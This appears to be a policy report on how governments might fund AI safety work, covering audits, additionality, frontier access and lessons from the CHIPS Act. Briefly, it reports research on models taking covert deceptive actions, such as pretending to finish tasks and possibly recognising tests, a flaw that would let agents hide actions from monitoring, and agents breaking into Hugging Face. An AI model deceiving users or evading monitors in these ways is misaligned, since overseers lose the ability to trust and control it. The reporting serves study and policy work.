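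Demand for auditors will soon rise. An Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their deadline for minimum internal standards. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test. For now, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is much easier than certifying that its models are safe.

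Governments could do the assessments themselves. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that this could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small American counterpart of Britain's AISI, would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. There are also no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. ARI, a US advocacy group, would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only when the market could resist capture by the companies it assesses.

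A different risk with public assessors is that they may treat comparable models inconsistently. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes how the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and later lifted the restrictions without explanation, while treating a similarly capable OpenAI model very differently. If certificates came with subsidies, officials with the same kind of discretion could decide which developer got paid.

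How a government pays private assessors matters too. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares a bounty for each unsafe company an assessor catches with a payment that the government takes back if the assessor misses one. Under the bounty, an assessor earns nothing extra when every company is safe. The second scheme rewards good work even then, but needs a separate body to find what the assessors missed.

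### When to pay for the work itself

The case for paying for inputs is clearest in early research, because a government cannot write a milestone for a discovery that nobody has thought of yet. Arbel says that AI does not yet have its equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a proven safety device that a law could require. Someone has to fund the search for one, including the attempts that fail. Rehse and Valet's milestone payments would go only to the first developer to succeed, so a small laboratory would have to finance years of work with no guarantee of income. Early research also produces the better tests that a government would need to pay for results later, so the government will have to pay for inputs first.

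Waiting for reliable certificates could also increase the danger, because in Gan's model safety knowledge gained early reduces all of the danger that follows. The best schedule Gan found for safety work at customers' expense starts with more than a third of compute devoted to safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the development of more capable models.

Relabelling capability work as safety work is less of a concern when the recipient is a university or non-profit group with no frontier model to sell. Such a group may still stretch the word "safety" to win a grant, but it gains much less from relabelling than a developer would, and officials can require it to publish its methods and data. Paying a developer for results makes most sense where outsiders can repeat the test with new questions, as they can for factual accuracy. For rarer and more serious dangers, a year or two without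 a disaster may reflect luck, so it would give a government little basis for paying a developer.

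## When does safety funding strengthen the largest developers?

Safety funding strengthens the largest developers if it frees their own money for other uses, improves the products they sell, pays for work only they can do or use, carries fixed costs that small firms struggle to meet, or produces results they keep to themselves. Any of these can happen whether the government subsidises spending or pays for results. A grant that meets one of these conditions may still be justified by the safety work it funds, but officials can check for each condition before awarding the money.

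### Money that replaces the developer's own

A large developer plans to spend $200 million on safety next year. The government gives it $50 million for safety work, and its total safety spending rises to $210 million. The grant's additionality, meaning the safety work that happens only because of it, is $10 million, so taxpayers pay $5 for each extra dollar of safety work. The other $40 million replaces money from the developer's own budget, which it can now spend on training a more capable model.

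Receipts won't reveal this, because the developer can truthfully show that it spent all $50 million of the grant on safety researchers and chips. The money it moved elsewhere was its own. Comparing its safety spending with the previous year's can be even more misleading. If the developer spent $150 million last year, its safety spending has risen by $60 million, so the $50 million grant seems to have produced more work than it paid for.

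An official therefore needs to know what the developer would have done anyway, and its promises are part of the evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that the six signatories agreed to under the White House Accord: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. CNA reports that the board committees should review compliance by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. If a government began subsidising basic audits of these companies in 2027, it would be paying for audits they had already agreed to. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use independent evaluators before the accord.

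However, the accord does not specify how deep the audits must go or name a common auditor, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. A developer could keep its promise with an undemanding audit, so a subsidy that covered only the extra cost of a more thorough one might still pay for scrutiny the developer had not already promised.

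Developers can also break their promises. After the 2024 US election, FedScoop asked 16 companies for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to the outgoing administration, and only some explicitly said yes. It was also unclear whether the companies would have done their earlier safety work without those commitments. In 2024, after a former safety researcher said OpenAI had not kept its 20 percent compute pledge, chief executive Sam Altman reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

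If officials count any safety spending above a developer's current level as additional, a company that broke its spending promise can claim more money than one that kept it. Counting only spending above the promised level avoids rewarding the broken promise, but a company that has fallen far short may then ignore the offer. The promised level is the better baseline for promises as recent and specific as those in the accord.

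To apply this test, the official could ask for the safety budget that the developer's board approved before the scheme was announced, add any legally required or publicly promised safety work that the budget leaves out, and count only work beyond that total as new. This works best for the first round of grants. Once developers expect another round, they have a reason to set low safety budgets, so the official will need other evidence, such as what similar companies spend.

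A university group with no other funding for a project will spend the whole grant on new work, because the grant has no existing spending to replace. Public money can also increase private spending, as it did in the study of defence research budgets, where companies responded to government funding by spending more of their own money. A large developer might do the same if a grant persuaded it to start a kind of safety work that it then continued at its own expense.

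### Safety work that makes a better product

When safety work makes a model more attractive to customers, the developer recovers some of the cost through sales, so a grant that pays for all of the work adds to its profit. If the extra sales would have covered the whole cost, the developer didn't need a grant.

Training from human feedback is the best-known example of safety work that paid off commercially. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it helped turn systems that only continued a text into chatbots that people would pay to use. Tsoy counts such training as a safety investment whose cost a provider can partly recover through access fees.

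The training OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce covert misbehaviour has the same double effect. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how they taught two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. They measured how often the models took "covert actions", which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other, though the models' ability to recognise tests may explain part of the drop. Pretending to have finished a task is OpenAI's example of the most common kind of deception in its products today. An AI agent that stops doing this is safer and also worth more to a business that relies on its work.

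A developer can receive this kind of help without receiving money. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using, and CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits of such partnerships. The testing made users safer and also made OpenAI's product easier to sell, a commercial benefit that would not appear in a list of grants.

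An official can look for this effect by asking an outside tester to compare how well the model does ordinary tasks, such as writing software or answering customers, before and after the safety work. If the model does noticeably better afterwards, the developer would probably have paid for at least part of the work itself.

Other safety work makes a product worse. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) cites research in which training from human feedback reduced performance, for example because the model hedged too much. A monitor that pauses an agent to check its actions also slows the customer down. Developers have the least commercial reason to do such work, so a grant for it is less likely to replace money they would have spent themselves or to improve their market position.

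### Work that needs a frontier model

Some dangers appear only in the most capable models or in the way their developers use them internally. If a government funds only research on such dangers, the money will go to the developers or to outside groups that the developers give access to. Few groups get this access, and Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

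Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain why this matters. They distinguish three kinds of access to a model:

- Black-box access: the evaluator can ask questions and read the answers.
- Grey-box access: the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
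- White-box access: the evaluator can examine all of the internal workings and retrain the model.

An evaluator with only black-box access is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Evaluators also need time to design tests for the particular model, correct mistakes and run the tests again. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

A few groups had much better access in 2026. Besides METR's arrangement with Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety group, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a three-week pilot that began in July. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Two months later, OpenAI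 announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people for four months, who can study selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

Critics say this is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that this kind of work has no standards yet.

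The dispute continued into early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the offer, that it covered the company's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive the arrangement is.

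Even a government institute can't count on access to new models. AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, it did not get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI because the White House wanted American officials to test them first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Researchers can also lose access to a model they already have. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the US export restrictions on Fable 5, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Charnock and colleagues note that other researchers need continued access to the same model to repeat an evaluation.

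A university could win a public grant for frontier research and be unable to do it because a developer refuses access. The power to refuse also gives the developer influence over the questions that publicly funded researchers ask. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that academics' reliance on companies for compute already has this effect. Hatheway notes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into industry. These figures show why academics depend on companies, but nobody has measured how much this dependence changes their research.

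An official assessing a project can ask whether the researchers could answer their question with an open-weight model, and how many organisations could use the result. For example, a better way to detect deception in small models could help universities and start-ups immediately, while a better way to supervise thousands of agents inside a frontier laboratory may have only a handful of users at first.

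Safety work on frontier models can later benefit others. Brundage and colleagues note that lessons from the most capable systems can improve the safeguards of weaker models that later run into similar risks. A small developer may next year face a problem that a large one is studying now. Businesses that build on a frontier model benefit as soon as its developer fixes a fault. A government could reasonably pay for such work even if the first recipient is one of the largest developers.

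### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

Suppose that applying for a grant, passing an audit and securing the research costs $1 million, whatever the size of the grant. A developer that receives $50 million has 98 percent of it left for safety work. One that receives $2 million has half left, and one that needs only $1 million has no reason to apply.

Privacy law offers evidence from a much larger group of companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One found that it reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1 percent. Another found that companies stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These averages are modest, but according to the review, the most reliable finding is that small firms bore the cost while large ones benefited from the resulting concentration.

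The estimates for AI rules are less certain. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites forecasts that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, or up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. A €400,000 bill would add 20 percent to the cost of a €2 million system but only 0.4 percent to that of a €100 million one.

Audits and security have similar fixed costs. A developer that opens its models to outsiders needs secure ways to share documents, records of who looked at what, legal agreements, and staff who can run all this. Charnock and colleagues warn that even frontier companies may lack people with the right experience or the time to do it. A start-up with 20 employees would find it much harder. Not taking part can hurt a company even more. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage with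 governments and regulated industries, so a subsidised certificate could help companies that can afford to earn it take customers from those that can't.

An official can estimate the full cost of taking part for the smallest eligible organisation and compare it with that organisation's likely grant. If most small applicants drop out between the first form and the final contract, the costs are probably too high, although some may leave for other reasons.

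Rules can also put the burden on the largest companies, as the revenue thresholds in California and Illinois do. Thresholds based on compute have a similar effect. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, far more than most small organisations can afford. Safety costs that fall mainly on companies of that size may help newcomers.

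### How safety demands can make entry easier

Jagadeesan and colleagues model an incumbent and an entrant that each have a stock of training examples. A company uses some examples to teach its model the most useful answers and the rest to teach the safest ones. Because the two kinds of answer differ, safety training reduces performance somewhat. A company damages its reputation if its model falls below a minimum level of safety, and this level is higher for the incumbent because regulators and the public watch it more closely. The entrant can enter the market once its model performs at least as well as the incumbent's.

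Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant faces no safety requirement. The incumbent makes no errors from lack of data, but it still loses some performance, G, because of its safety training. The entrant's only loss comes from having too little data. That loss shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is its number of examples and ν measures how quickly more data helps. The entrant catches up when the two losses are equal, so, leaving out a constant factor,

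N = G^(−1/ν)

The entrant therefore needs only a finite amount of data to match a rival with an unlimited supply. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate of 0.34 for ν in language models. At that value, doubling the performance that the incumbent gives up for safety cuts the data the entrant needs by a factor of nearly eight.

With a limited supply of data, the size of the incumbent's dataset matters more. While that dataset is small, the entrant needs roughly as much data as the incumbent has. Beyond a certain size, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly. If the incumbent's dataset grows tenfold, the entrant needs only about 5.6 times as much data as before. Eventually, more data for the incumbent hardly raises the entrant's requirement.

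The entrant loses the advantage of lighter scrutiny as its safety requirement approaches the incumbent's. The amount of data it needs then depends on the gap between the best performance each company could reach under its own requirement. If a large gap halves, the entrant needs about eight times as much data, and if a smaller gap halves, it needs about 15 times as much. A scheme that holds every company to the same standard would therefore remove the entrant's advantage.

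In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, if researchers find a way to make AI systems safer without losing performance, the incumbent gives up less performance for safety and the entrant needs more data to catch up. Funding such research could make entry harder even if the researchers publish everything. This would be a poor reason to stop funding it, because the entrant's advantage came from selling a less safe system. Jagadeesan and colleagues also warn of "a race to the bottom for safety".

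The model covers only data and leaves out the need for chips and money, which keeps most newcomers away from the frontier. It assumes that every customer chooses the AI model with the best overall performance, but a bank or hospital might insist on an audited one. It doesn't cover whether the entrant survives. Although it is good evidence that safety demands don't have to protect incumbents, it only weakly supports the claim that they will help anyone enter the frontier market.

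### Results that stay private

When a developer keeps the results of publicly funded safety work to itself, its competitors must repeat the work or go without. If a $20 million project finds a cheaper way to monitor AI agents, and four rivals each have to spend the same amount to rediscover it, they will spend another $80 million in total. Until they rediscover it, the funded developer can run its agents more cheaply or more safely than they can.

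The pilot review at OpenAI shows how unevenly findings can be shared. METR and Redwood found several flaws in the company's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. If a government paid for a review on these terms, the developer would get detailed advice, while its competitors would learn little they could use.

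The terms for the newer assessments are more open in some respects. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will also publish its findings, but OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

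Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying trade secrets to rivals. But evaluators who move between companies can also spread good practice. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit of auditing is that auditors can pass effective safeguards from more experienced developers to less experienced ones. Before paying for a project, an official should find out who decides what to withhold and for how long, and whether a competitor that received no money could use the main finding from the public version alone.

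When one developer publishes its safety work, many others can benefit. OpenAI and Apollo published their work on covert behaviour, including the failures that remained after training. Training from human feedback spread so widely that, in Tsoy's model, a travel agency might use it on its own chatbot. A small developer still needs the staff and compute to apply a published method, but it doesn't have to pay to discover it.

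Outside research can also weaken an incumbent's position by exposing its faults. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated and published their findings. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They may therefore have missed a lot, but customers and regulators still learned things about the company that they could not have found out themselves. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, closer scrutiny of this kind forces an incumbent to give up more performance for safety, which makes it easier for an entrant to catch up.

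## What happens when one subsidy programme has many goals?

A government that wants safer AI, more domestic computing power and good jobs can run a separate programme for each goal or combine them in one. A combined programme may be easier to pass, because each goal attracts its own supporters, but officials then have to decide what to do when the goals conflict. The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which paid companies to build chip factories in the United States, is a well-documented recent example. The officials who ran it say that the childcare condition, which critics mocked most, added almost no delay, while a less famous condition on builders' wages added a great deal.

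### Why two targets usually need two instruments

In 1952, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the rule that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. A target is a specific result the government wants, and an instrument is something it can set directly, such as a tax rate or a grant budget.

A single subsidy may be unable to meet two targets exactly. Suppose a government wants AI developers to add 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity and carry out 60 extra safety studies, but can offer only a general grant. Each $10 million adds 10 megawatts, and developers use some of the new capacity to carry out three of the studies. A budget of $100 million meets the capacity target but produces only 30 studies. A budget of $200 million produces all 60 studies but adds twice as much capacity as the government wanted.

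Now the government adds a second grant that developers may spend only on safety studies. Each $10 million pays for 12 studies and adds no capacity. If g is the general budget and e the earmarked one, both in millions of dollars, the government needs

g = 100 (megawatts)

0.3g + 1.2e = 60 (studies)

The general grant pays for the capacity and 30 of the studies, and $25 million of earmarked money pays for the other 30. The total is $125 million, compared with $200 million for the general grant alone. The earmarked money helps only because it produces a different mix of results. A tax credit that also bought ten megawatts for every three studies would not reduce the total.

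The rule applies to exact targets. If surplus capacity does no harm and money is plentiful, one large grant can meet both minimums. The rule also depends on officials knowing what each dollar will achieve, which they rarely do. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) makes the related argument that a mixture of regulation, taxes, subsidies and targeted grants may work better than a single subsidy when several markets fail at once and a government also cares about who gains.

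A condition attached to a grant is an instrument too. If the government pays developers $100 million for the capacity and also requires 30 more studies that cost $25 million in total, the developers will ask for $125 million or build less, unless the original grant was more than they needed.

Goals support each other when work towards one also advances the other, as the new capacity does here by making some safety studies possible. They compete when work towards one sets the other back. If the new data centres drew engineers away from safety work, each $10 million of general grants might reduce the number of safety studies by one. No general grant, however large, would then reach the safety target, and the earmarked budget would have to rise to about $58 million. The conflict is more serious in Jensen and colleagues' race model, where cheaper compute makes developers less safe. Even compatible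 goals can compete for the same money and officials' time.

### The CHIPS Act and the "everything bagel"

The US share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Congress responded with the CHIPS Act, mainly to secure the supply of chips. The Act gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion for companies that built or expanded chip factories in the country. A separate tax credit covered 25 percent of their investment, and Congress later raised it to 35 percent.

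Congress set some of the conditions. Companies had to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage and submit a workforce plan. They could not use grant money to buy back their own shares, and for ten years they faced limits on expanding in China. The department added other conditions when it invited applications in February 2023. Any company that asked for more than $150 million had to plan childcare for its factory and construction workers, which The 19th (2024) described as a first for a federal grant programme. Companies that received more than $150 million also had to share part of any profits far above their forecasts.

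The journalist Ezra Klein called this style of policy "everything-bagel liberalism", after a bread roll covered in many toppings. He argued that the Biden administration kept adding goals instead of choosing one and building a programme around it. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* cites the argument that officials can't tell which projects deserve money without market prices. It also objects that companies could still buy back shares with their other funds, which implies that the programme needed a stricter condition, whereas Klein's criticism implies that it needed fewer.

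Three of the programme's leaders replied in a Statecraft interview, *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* Mike Schmidt directed the CHIPS office, Todd Fisher ran its investments and Sara Myers ran its operations. They said the office judged applications in six categories and gave the most weight to economic and national security. Companies had to reach a minimum in every category, but the office didn't use a points system. It asked for a childcare plan without dictating its contents. Schmidt spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, and he estimated that about 30 minutes of that time was on childcare.

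Fisher added that Micron, a maker of memory chips, was already building a large childcare centre in Idaho because it needed to attract workers. Here the social and industrial goals supported each other. The condition may also have changed little, since at least one large applicant wanted childcare anyway.

### Who received the money

By the end of January 2025, the department had awarded $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2025) counted 20 awards and up to $33.7 billion in direct funding. The difference matches a separate award of about $3 billion to Intel for secure defence chips.

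| Company | Direct funding | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | none |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | none |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | none |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | none |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | none |
| 13 others | $2.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The four largest recipients got 83 percent of the direct funding. This followed from the main goal, because they are four of the only five companies in the world that can make the most advanced chips. The fifth, SK Hynix, also received an award.

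The office did try to avoid overpaying them. Fisher said the makers of advanced chips had asked for at least $70 billion in total, and they received about $25 billion. For each project, the office estimated the rate of return and then how much public money would raise it to the level the company required before investing, a process Schmidt called as much an art as a science. The aim was to pay only for factories that would not otherwise be built, although a company knows its own requirements better than any official does.

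The money moved slowly because the Commerce Department paid companies as they reached agreed milestones. According to MeriTalk, it had paid out $6 billion by July 2025, when companies had completed 24 of 161 milestones. *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 49 projects at 24 companies. Manufacturing Dive puts the total paid by the time of that report at $13.1 billion. If this includes the $5.7 billion that Intel received in August 2025, that payment accounts for about four-fifths of the increase since July.

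### Whether the Act created jobs

Supporters had also promised jobs. Erten and colleagues looked for them in county employment records because company-level data were not yet available. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. They first compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries. They then compared the 83 counties with chip fabrication plants to counties with only other kinds of chip facility.

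The first comparison showed an extra 110 chip jobs per county and the second 180, about 12 percent more in each case. Multiplying by the number of counties gives roughly 16,400 and 14,900 jobs nationwide. Erten and colleagues estimated another 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related industries, mainly construction.

Two economists who commented on the paper were not fully persuaded. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers, so they could not show what would have happened to chip employment without the Act. Chips were also in short supply worldwide at the time, and on one reading of the data, chip employment in Germany grew similarly. Pinelopi Goldberg noted that nearly all the national gains had disappeared by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel. Erten and colleagues replied that the shortage began about five months before hiring rose.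 They had also compared chip counties that later received awards with those that did not, and still found an increase, though a smaller one.

These estimates are nearly useless for judging the conditions because hiring rose before the department announced the childcare and profit-sharing rules in 2023. Hiring began to rise in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, and levelled off by the end of 2022.

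There is less evidence on the Act's social goals, and it is not encouraging. Goldberg observed that the counties with chip factories were already among the most prosperous in the country. Bilge Erten said that, in preliminary data, most wage increases went to workers who were more likely to be college-educated, male and white.

### Which conditions cost time

The programme's leaders say they lost the most time over money and contracts, and over rules that another institution controlled. Their account differs from the "everything bagel" criticism that too many goals slowed the programme.

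| Issue | Who had the final say | What the programme's leaders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare plans | CHIPS office | Almost no delay |
| Security rules, including limits on Chinese equipment | Mostly the CHIPS office | Real friction and long talks with some companies |
| Prevailing wages | Department of Labor | Serious difficulty over past work |
| Environmental review | Courts, if someone sued | Heavy preparation, until Congress exempted most projects |
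| Size and timing of awards | CHIPS office and companies | The longest stage of the preliminary talks |
| Contract terms | CHIPS office and companies | Long disputes over who bore the risk |

The wage rule comes from the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931. Marginal Revolution's *Rescind Davis Bacon* (2026) quotes Schmidt on why it was so hard to apply. The government maintains more than 130,000 wage rates for different trades and places, and the jobs in a chip factory do not always fit them. The office had also encouraged companies to start building before they received awards. Once a company accepted money for a factory, the wage rule applied to work it had already done there. On a large site, the company might have to trace 20,000 workers who had left, through more than 300 subcontractors, and pay each the difference. Schmidt put the possible extra cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

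The blog argues that Congress should repeal the wage law, and guesses that companies spent as much on paperwork as on higher pay, but offers no accounts to support this. OnLabor, a blog on labour issues, notes that others saw the era's investment laws as good for business, workers and national security together. Fisher agreed with paying prevailing wages. He complained about the paperwork for past work, which he said the office should have prepared for sooner. A rule that covered only work done after an award would have removed much of the problem while keeping the goal.

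Contracts were slow because companies feared that a future administration would change the terms. They asked who would be running the office in ten years and wanted a guarantee that they would be paid if they met the terms. When Schmidt asked TSMC's lawyer how the American contract compared with the Japanese one, the lawyer said that there was no Japanese contract and that Japan paid after TSMC sent proof of its investment. Schmidt thought this probably made Japan's system sound simpler than it was.

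In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt and Fisher described what they would do differently. Schmidt would make simple tax credits the default and let officials negotiate individual awards only where there was a strong case, because such discretion invites political abuse. Fisher also likes tax credits, but said that credits could not have got a company to build an additional factory or bring a particular technology to the country. Tinbergen's rule leaves room for both, since credits raise investment generally and negotiated awards can direct it.

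Fisher also regretted having no tool to increase demand. The office could pay for a factory but could only urge companies such as Apple and Nvidia to buy from it. Intel later delayed a planned factory in Ohio from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and said it might cancel the project if it could not find customers.

### Whether the conditions slowed construction

Several companies fell behind schedule, and the Congressional Research Service collected explanations from them and others. TSMC blamed a shortage of specialised workers for the delay to its first Arizona factory, and uncertainty about federal funding for the delay to its second. Local officials attributed Micron's delay in New York to shortages of labour and supplies, and environmental planning may have contributed. Childcare and profit sharing are not among the main causes the Service discusses.

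That fits the officials' account but does not prove it. A company negotiating for billions of dollars has good reason not to criticise its funder's favourite policies in public. "Uncertainty about funding" could also include time that officials spent on the conditions. In March 2024, CHIPS for America's *Principles for Engagement with CHIPS Applicants During Due Diligence Phase* required every company with preliminary terms to discuss its workforce plans further, so other people must have spent time on the subject even if Schmidt spent little. Chodorow-Reich thought that the workforce and childcare requirements had probably contributed to the delays, but he did not estimate by how much. Erten and colleagues cite research showing that a different requirement, proof of support from state and local governments, held back some applicants.

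How much delay the conditions caused is a matter of opinion, because nobody ran a comparable American programme without them. A comparison with Japan does not settle the question. *Chips in the Desert* (Bue, 2026) describes how TSMC finished a factory in Kumamoto in two years while its Arizona project suffered a third delay, but the Arizona project was much larger and more complex, and the first Kumamoto factory makes less advanced chips.

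The programme's overall success is also hard to separate from the effects of outside events. Its leaders point to more than $600 billion in announced private investment and to TSMC's production of advanced chips in Arizona. They also acknowledge that the AI boom, which they had not foreseen, would have caused a wave of factory building somewhere even without the Act. Schmidt thinks the Act's main effect was to bring a good share of that building to the United States.

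### How Intel's grant became a government shareholding

The companies were right to fear that the terms would change. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from the defence chip programme. According to Intel, the government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in the resulting profits. The government has no seat on the board and must generally vote as the board recommends.

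Under the original award, Intel had to reach construction and production milestones to be paid, but the new agreement dropped that requirement. The shares give taxpayers a much larger claim on Intel's success than profit sharing would have, but they do less to make Intel build factories. The main safeguard lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. This discourages Intel from selling the factories but not from delaying their construction. Intel was still working on the Ohio site in June 2026.

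The deal has done well financially so far. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give…* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, valued the stake at $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. These figures include shares the government does not yet hold. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* reports that Intel issued about 275 million shares at first and set aside the rest, which it releases as it receives payments for the defence work. A high share price is also poor evidence about chip supply, because it can move with the whole technology sector.

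An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued the company and the Department of Commerce over how the government obtained its stake. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* reports internal notes of a call in which a department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the discussion for a negotiation. The lawyer added that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Paisner calls this extortion, while Intel and the department say the deal was legal.

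By July 2026, the administration had made more than 20 such deals, according to The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda*. Supporters say that private investors will not pay for factories and mines that national security requires. Critics reply that a government has a conflict of interest when it regulates, funds and partly owns the same company, and that competitors may lose out to a politically connected rival. GAO found that the department now considers whether a company will offer shares when deciding the size of its award, and that it has amended the existing awards of 14 companies. Erten and colleagues suggest that loans combined with options to buy shares could give taxpayers part of the gains with fewer problems of government control. This choice also matters for proposed public stakes in AI companies.

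### Lessons for AI safety

The CHIPS office could give childcare little weight because its leaders had already decided that security came first. Fisher said that some projects were important enough to outweigh weaknesses elsewhere in an application. In a programme meant mainly to expand domestic AI computing, officials under pressure to close deals would have the same reason to accept a weak safety plan from a developer they badly wanted to fund. A government that cares about safety for its own sake should therefore give safety work a separate budget, or set a minimum safety standard that the officials negotiating deals cannot waive.

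Safety requirements could also cause problems like those over wages. If support for an AI developer depended on a certificate from a separate safety institute, the institute's backlog could hold up every award. Rules that covered models the developer had already trained could force it to reconstruct old tests and records. Settling the requirements first and applying them only to new work would be cheaper.

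The childcare condition is a poor guide to how burdensome a safety condition would be. Safety requirements can change how an AI model behaves, what it can do and when its developer may release it, whereas a nursery doesn't change the chips a factory makes. The CHIPS Act's security rules are a closer comparison, since they restricted the equipment companies could use and required hard bargaining. Officials could also see whether a company had finished a factory, but nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and confirm that it is safe.

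Speed also matters more in AI than in chipmaking. The first large CHIPS awards became final in November 2024, 27 months after the Act became law. ChatGPT was released after Congress passed the Act and was almost two years old when TSMC signed its final agreement. A detailed safety condition that took as long to negotiate could apply to models no longer in use.

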